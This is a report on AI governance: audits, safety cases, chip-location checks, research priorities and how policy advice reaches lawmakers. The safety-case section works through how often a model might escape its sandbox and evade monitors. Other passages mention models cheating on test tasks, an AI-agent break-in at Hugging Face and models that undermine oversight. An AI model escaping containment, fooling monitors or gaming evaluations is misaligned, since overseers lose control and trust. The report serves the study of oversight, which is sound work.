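If only one section is false, the chance of catching it is 10%. A related published method can also miss small deceptions, such as small amounts of harmful training data. Training involves randomness, so even a rerun of an honestly reported run may not match exactly. Inspectors also can't rerun a training run that nobody declared, so they would need a way to find hidden runs, for instance by tracking chips.

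The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers can move them fairly easily, and nobody can tell where a chip is after export. Reuel and colleagues describe a way to check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server, which sends a query that only that chip can answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because the signal travels both ways. A slow reply is inconclusive because networks also cause delays. The check fails if someone can copy the chip's identity, so researchers are working on identifiers that are hard to fake.

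A rule can work with an imperfect check if the penalty is large enough. If a company would gain $1 billion from a false record and has a 65% chance of being caught, a penalty above about $1.5 billion ($1 billion / 0.65) would deter it. No court can reliably fine a country, so an analyst working on a treaty would ask whether inspectors could find a violation early enough for the other side to respond. That may favour simple checks, such as visits to large data centres, over detailed checks of how a developer trained a model.

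### Audits without agreed standards

The White House accord of September 2026 is the most prominent promise of outside audits. President Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and a committee of independent directors makes sure problems are fixed. The accord carries no penalties and doesn't specify what auditors must test, who qualifies as independent or whether anyone must publish the results. State legislators have also taken up audits in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405.

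Financial auditors check a company's accounts against published accounting rules, so a second auditor can repeat the work. AI auditors have no comparable rules for judging whether a model is safe enough. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. An auditor who counts cheating on the test tasks as failure would find that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't need them, while one who counts it as success would find that it does. Both could be honest and competent, and a company that chooses its own auditor could pick the first.

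Some audits could begin before that dispute ends. An auditor can already check a company's records to see whether it ran the tests it promised, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether anyone responded to the alarms. Judging whether the safeguards are adequate also requires an agreed scientific method. An analyst could therefore advise a legislature to require audits of records now and add audits of adequacy later, one type of danger at a time, as methods mature. The public would need to know that a clean audit of a company's records doesn't mean its model is safe.

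OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to write the missing standards themselves. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that the three were working on a standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it is modelled on the American self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. OpenAI has separately called for international standards, which it said could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" (*OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, Business Today).

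The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch their safety body by early 2027, without government oversight. This is an important difference from the brokers' self-regulator on which it is modeled, because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises that regulator and approves its rules. Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (2026), a Chinese summary of the plan, adds that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, and some people in the industry fear that the standards could shut out competitors.

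The pool of qualified people is also small. The possible scientific advisers reportedly include the head of METR, which evaluates the same companies' models, though the planners hadn't contacted everyone on their list. An analyst could recommend conflict-of-interest rules that other professions already use, such as a ban on auditing a company that recently employed you, or a shared fund that pays auditors so that no developer pays its own.

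### Safety cases as a bridge

A safety case could give auditors something definite to examine while standards are still forming. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. An early proposal for AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The developer must make the argument, which a reviewer then checks for flaws.

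A simple case might claim that training a certain model won't harm anyone outside the company. The developer would split this claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each. Suppose the model tries to escape in one training run out of 1,000, the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) fails to hold it one time in 100, and monitors miss one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in

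0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = one run in a million.

If a model skilled enough to escape the sandbox can always fool the monitors too, the figure is one in 100,000. A good safety case would state and defend the assumption that the two layers fail independently, so that a reviewer could ask for a test in which one model attacks both.

OpenAI endorsed the idea on 28 September 2026, two months after announcing that its models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which the company calls "an aspirational north star".

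The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several specific measures in OpenAI's guidelines, such as avoiding rewards for cheating, having models attack the sandbox to find its weak points, and keeping tamper-proof records of what agents did. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

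Lawmakers could adopt some of these measures almost unchanged, since an inspector can check whether records can be altered or whether a run stopped after an unanswered alarm. The automatic pause also addresses a failure in the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI missed or didn't act on several warning signs, but it would have helped only if the company's systems had rated those signs as high priority. The guidelines don't cover the use of models inside the company or by the public. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

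Under OpenAI's proposal, all the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant writes the safety case, but a government regulator can refuse permission. To turn OpenAI's proposal into a rule, a legislature would have to name an outside reviewer, say what evidence is good enough, and decide what happens when the reviewer rejects a case.

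Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, has long argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. A regulator could guard against this by paying a second team to argue that the system is dangerous.

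OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour. No one has a tested theory of when a model will try to leave its sandbox, whereas engineers can calculate how often a valve will stick. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would put the company "miles ahead" of present practice. For now, safety cases are probably more useful for exposing weak assumptions than for proving that a risk is below a legal limit.

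### Research priorities agreed in Singapore

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They came from frontier developers, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. Their consensus treats three topics as critical after the events of the previous year, though it doesn't rank every topic. The first is preventing the misuse of AI and helping society withstand it, especially cyberattacks, biological weapons and fake sexual images. The second is making models with published weights safer, since these trail the best closed models by only 3 to 12 months. The third is developing tests and controls that still work on a model that recognises when it is being tested or tries to undermine oversight.

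In every area they discussed, participants wanted agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities where outsiders can test models, and hardware that lets companies or even countries prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing secrets. They also wanted shared incident reporting and better safety practices within organisations, both of which depend as much on management and law as on science.

In a few areas, rules needn't wait for more research. The participants considered the science on sexual images of children comparatively mature, and the main task there is to get developers to adopt shared data filters, detection tools and labels. They also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

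## How analysis reaches decision makers, and whether it changes decisions

The researchers who met in Singapore could agree on priorities but couldn't make any developer follow them. That requires their findings to reach people with the power to act, in a form those people can use, before they decide. The main routes are scientific reports, government testing institutes, testimony, staff work inside government, public consultations and draft laws.

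### How the International AI Safety Report is made

A scientific synthesis summarises the research on a subject for officials who don't have time to read it. The British government announced the main one on AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UK government (2025) has agreed to run the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent host.

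The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for the first edition. The chair made the final decisions on its scope, writers and wording. Countries at the summit nominated members of an advisory panel, which had to meet at least twice to comment on drafts. If the members couldn't agree, the chair decided, and anyone who still objected could have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

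The UK government says these rules drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They give governments less control than the IPCC does. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which commits them to the text but lets a few of them block a sentence. Bengio can keep a finding that a government dislikes, but that government can more easily ignore a text it never approved. The United States declined to back the second edition.

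More than 30 people wrote that edition. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed the whole text. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies among the reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Companies can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they also have a reason to press for softer wording. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, and doing the same here would let readers check for such pressure.

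The report makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for countries with different views on regulation to support it. But its choice of topics affects what officials pay attention to. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise from the most capable AI, while the first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

Panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, and the UK government sent an advance copy of the first edition to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The second edition has 220 pages. In October 2025, the team began issuing shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the report's chair says that AI is progressing faster than efforts to manage its risks, so it is now up to policymakers to act.

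### From a test result to a minister

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests models itself, often before developers release them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but notes that it can't legally compel a company to share a model. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

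In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. WSOC-TV published a version in which the institute "is not certain". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* kept the condition that current trends continue but left out the directors' uncertainty.

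Burnham used the letter to argue for an agreement on AI among the G20 countries in 2027, but that doesn't show that it changed his mind. The letter is dated the day before he spoke, and his office published it, so he may have wanted support for a proposal he had already chosen.

Officials also need findings in a different form from the one researchers publish. A briefing usually states the claim, the analyst's confidence in it, the decision it affects and the options. For example, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models (which anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

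The table shows how an analyst might present this to a health minister. The confidence ratings, decision and options are hypothetical.

| Part of the briefing | What the minister reads |
|---|---|
| Claim | Models that anyone can download are four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. |
| Confidence | High that the gap is under a year. Moderate that it has shrunk, because the old and new ranges overlap and the new one comes from two models. Low that the next gap will be the same. |
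| Decision | How quickly must hospitals fix weak systems after a closed model shows a new hacking skill? |
| Options | Keep the present nine-month deadline, set a four-month deadline for the most exposed systems, or pay a central team to help hospitals meet it. |

With a nine-month deadline, hospitals could be exposed for two to five months after an open model acquires the new skill. With the 2025 gap, the exposure would have been three months at most. This calculation assumes that the next gap will resemble the last one, which the briefing should state. The minister would also need the cost of each option, which the institute's tests can't provide.

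### Work inside legislatures and agencies

A US congressional committee invites a few witnesses to a hearing, where they usually speak for about five minutes each and answer questions. Their testimony goes on the public record, but the committee's staff choose most of the witnesses and may prefer people who support the chair's position. Private briefings for staff can be more useful, because staff write the memos and the questions and can admit in private what they don't understand.

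Legislators rarely have time to study an issue fully, so they often follow colleagues and experts they trust. Perry and Uuk (2019) explain in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* that this reliance gives a few leaders and institutions disproportionate power. It also means a good paper from an unknown group may have less effect than a phone call from a trusted adviser.

Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon fellowship pay specialists to work in government, usually for a year or two. The host office gets expertise it might not be able to afford, and the fellow learns which proposals could be adopted there. Secondments work similarly, except that a university, company or another agency lends the specialist.

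Consultations are open to people without such contacts. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it must normally publish the proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so a comment can matter even if the agency disagrees with it. International bodies usually have no such duty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a response to a draft plan for a UN panel on AI, suggested reports twice a year, extra reports on urgent topics, and an annual report timed for the UN's global meeting on AI governance.

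Legal drafting turns a proposal into definitions, duties and penalties. Nonpartisan lawyers in Congress draft bills for members, but outside groups often supply a first version. A definition can greatly affect what a law achieves. For example, the Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's reporting duty because of a definition in the law.

### Policy windows

A well-drafted proposal can still go unused for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why by describing three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists develop, and political changes such as elections and shifts in public opinion. A "policy window" opens when a pressing problem or a political change makes action possible. A "policy entrepreneur" can then bring the streams together by presenting a ready proposal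 as the answer. If no proposal is ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

Perry and Uuk apply this account to AI risk. They emphasise that more information can't always settle what kind of problem an issue is. Research could show how AIDS spreads, for example, but not whether officials should treat it as a health, educational or moral issue. Similarly, an official could treat a break-in by AI agents as a crime, a product defect or a threat to national security, and a different agency would take the lead in each case.

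The type of policy also affects who fights over it. Perry and Uuk expect mainly regulators, experts and companies to contest safety standards, while a basic income for people who lose work to AI would divide the whole country into winners and losers. In 2019 they thought AI risk was too remote and abstract for many groups to organise around. The break-ins of 2026 have changed that. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen as an issue since he took office in July.

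They also suggest that entrepreneurs succeed partly by manipulating busy officials, for instance by dividing a large request into small steps that each seem safe. Such manipulation conflicts with the analyst's duty to report evidence against a favoured option. An analyst has to frame an issue somehow, but an official who later discovers a weakness the analyst hid may stop trusting everything else the analyst says.

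Kingdon's account is easier to apply to the past than to the future. Once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable political mood that came before it. The account gives analysts a reason to prepare proposals early, but they can't use it to predict when a window will open.

### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

California has a fairly complete public record of how advice and a law developed together. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Early in 2025 that bill's author, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, at first a narrow proposal to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. The group of academics Newsom had asked for advice published a draft of their report in March and the final version in June. In July Wiener added duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and he presented these changes as based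 on the group's recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

These documents prove that Wiener knew of the report, changed his bill after it appeared and credited it, but not that the law would have been different without it. SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so Wiener didn't need the academics to suggest them. The report may have mattered more as a guide to which parts of the old bill Newsom would accept. For example, Wiener never brought back the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

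The report also had limited influence over whether its recommendations became law. The academics favoured outside assessment, and the July text would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill and worked for its passage. National politics also helped the bill pass. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Congress rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted down days before Wiener's July changes.

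An invented calculation shows how little a match between a report and a law can prove. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the report influenced the law. A match is 80% likely if it did and 60% likely if it didn't, because both drew on an earlier bill. After finding a match, the analyst should put the chance of influence at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%.

An unusual shared detail would be stronger evidence of influence. If the law repeated a definition that had a 40% chance of appearing with influence and a 5% chance without it, the probability of influence would rise from 50% to about 89% (0.4 / 0.45). Dated drafts or interviews with Wiener's staff might provide evidence of that kind.

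### CSET and chip export controls

CSET, a Washington think tank, began studying the chip supply chain soon after its founding in 2019. In papers from 2020 and early 2021, its researcher Saif Khan and his colleagues explained that China's chip factories depended on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. They proposed that the three countries jointly restrict exports of the machines. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own limits on equipment exports in 2023.

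The match is close for equipment but weaker for chips. Khan's papers favoured limits on chips for particular uses and users, while the 2022 rule restricted sales of the most powerful chips to all of China. American policy was also moving in this direction before the papers appeared. The first Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines from China and restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese technology company.

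CSET may have had more influence through its people than through its papers. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in 2021, and Khan and other CSET staff also took posts there. The papers show what Khan thought before he entered government, but only internal records and interviews could show what he argued afterwards and whether his colleagues would have written the same rule without him. Even proof of his influence wouldn't show that the controls worked, because that also depends on smuggling and on China's ability to make its own chips.

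### What state committees wrote about

Migineishvili and colleagues found that 31 American states had set up committees on AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They compared the risks in those reports with the ones in the MIT AI Risk Repository. This catalogue draws on 65 documents and uses the same 24 types of risk as the Delphi study of 272 experts.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
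|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

(The text of the study gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons in the state reports, but 16% fits better, since it is about three reports out of 18.)

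The largest gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If each report independently had a 48% chance of mentioning AI that pursues its own goals, the probability that none of the 18 would mention it is about one in 130,000. But the comparison favours the researchers, because the repository selects documents that set out to classify risks, while many committees were asking how AI could help state agencies or the local economy. Most of the state reports also came out in 2023 or 2024, before much of the recent evidence. The study includes California's 2023 report on generative AI, but not the report that preceded SB 53.

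The study therefore shows that these risks rarely appeared in the committees' reports, but it doesn't show why. Committee members may never have heard of the research, or they may have thought catastrophic risks were a federal matter. The choice of advisers could also have influenced the reports. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups.

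### Who shapes what officials hear

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry influences policy in ways that harm the public interest. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly American, held in early 2024. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influence policy by shaping which problems officials discuss and how they discuss them. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over information in 9.

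Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, although public debate often focuses on large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors. The interview counts are a rough guide, because the interviewers showed people a list of possible mechanisms of capture and asked which mattered most. They also didn't contact anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models. Industry groups employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures the paper cites from outside the interviews.

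Officials can't simply exclude companies, because companies know the most about their own systems. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable, and recommend giving governments and civil society more technical staff, independent funding and access to models. These measures would help them check information like that in the British institute's letter. According to Inc. Russia, the letter includes an estimate that each OpenAI researcher now directs AI work equal to almost six eight-hour workdays per day. The directors acknowledged that much of their data came from developers' internal estimates.

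Another risk is that the institute, which depends on companies to grant it access voluntarily, might avoid conclusions that would upset them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute's warning to Burnham is only weak evidence of independence, since company leaders had voiced similar concerns. Publishing a finding that a major developer disputed would be stronger evidence.

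Philanthropic money raises a similar concern. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has long treated catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. It provided $55 million to start CSET and has been a major funder of the Horizon fellowship. Wei and colleagues use a definition that covers only industry, but foundations can also fund research, build networks and help place people in government. If most of the available experts share one funder's concerns, an official may mistake their agreement for the view of the whole field.

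Defenders reply that a foundation doesn't profit from a weak rule, that the offices hosting fellows choose whom to accept, and that the alternative is often company money or no expert. The lack of profit makes corrupt motives less likely, but a funder can still narrow the range of views by supporting people it finds persuasive. The state reports suggest that this influence has limits, since none of them mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, one of the risks this network has worked hardest to publicise. But they are weak evidence about Washington, where the fellowships mainly operate. Publicly funding fellowships and disclosing who pays each fellow would reduce the problem without depriving offices of expertise.

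### Research that may never be used

Much of this research may prove useless, as experts told 80,000 Hours, but a few successes can justify many failures. Suppose 100 studies cost $200,000 each, and one of them improves a rule, producing $50 million in benefits. Together the studies cost $20 million, so they were worth funding even if the other 99 had no effect. The calculation fails if someone else would have produced the useful study anyway, or if officials would have adopted the same rule without it.

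Nobody can reliably predict which studies will be useful, but funders can avoid some failures by asking each applicant which decision the work might change, who will make it and when. Basic research would need a looser test, because it may affect decisions only after other researchers have built on it.

Some people in the field also think it employs too many researchers and too few advocates. They argue that research changes policy only when someone presents it to officials, so each extra study adds little if few people are available to present it. If 200 researchers each produced two usable findings a year and 50 advocates could each bring four to officials, half of the 400 findings would never reach an official. Hiring more researchers would only increase the number left over.

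This example leaves out researchers who brief officials themselves and government institutes with direct access to ministers. It also treats every finding as equally ready for use, although an advocate who gets a meeting but has no precise proposal may waste it. American tax law partly explains the imbalance, because it limits lobbying by charities and stops private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying.

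SB 53 needed both academic analysis and advocacy. Academics gave Newsom the account of the problem he had requested, while advocacy groups supported a bill that legislators could vote on. The literature count in *Advanced AI Governance* suggests that the greatest shortage is in drafting concrete proposals, the stage between these two. A funder who agreed could pay lawyers and former legislative staff to turn existing research into bill text before the next opportunity to legislate.
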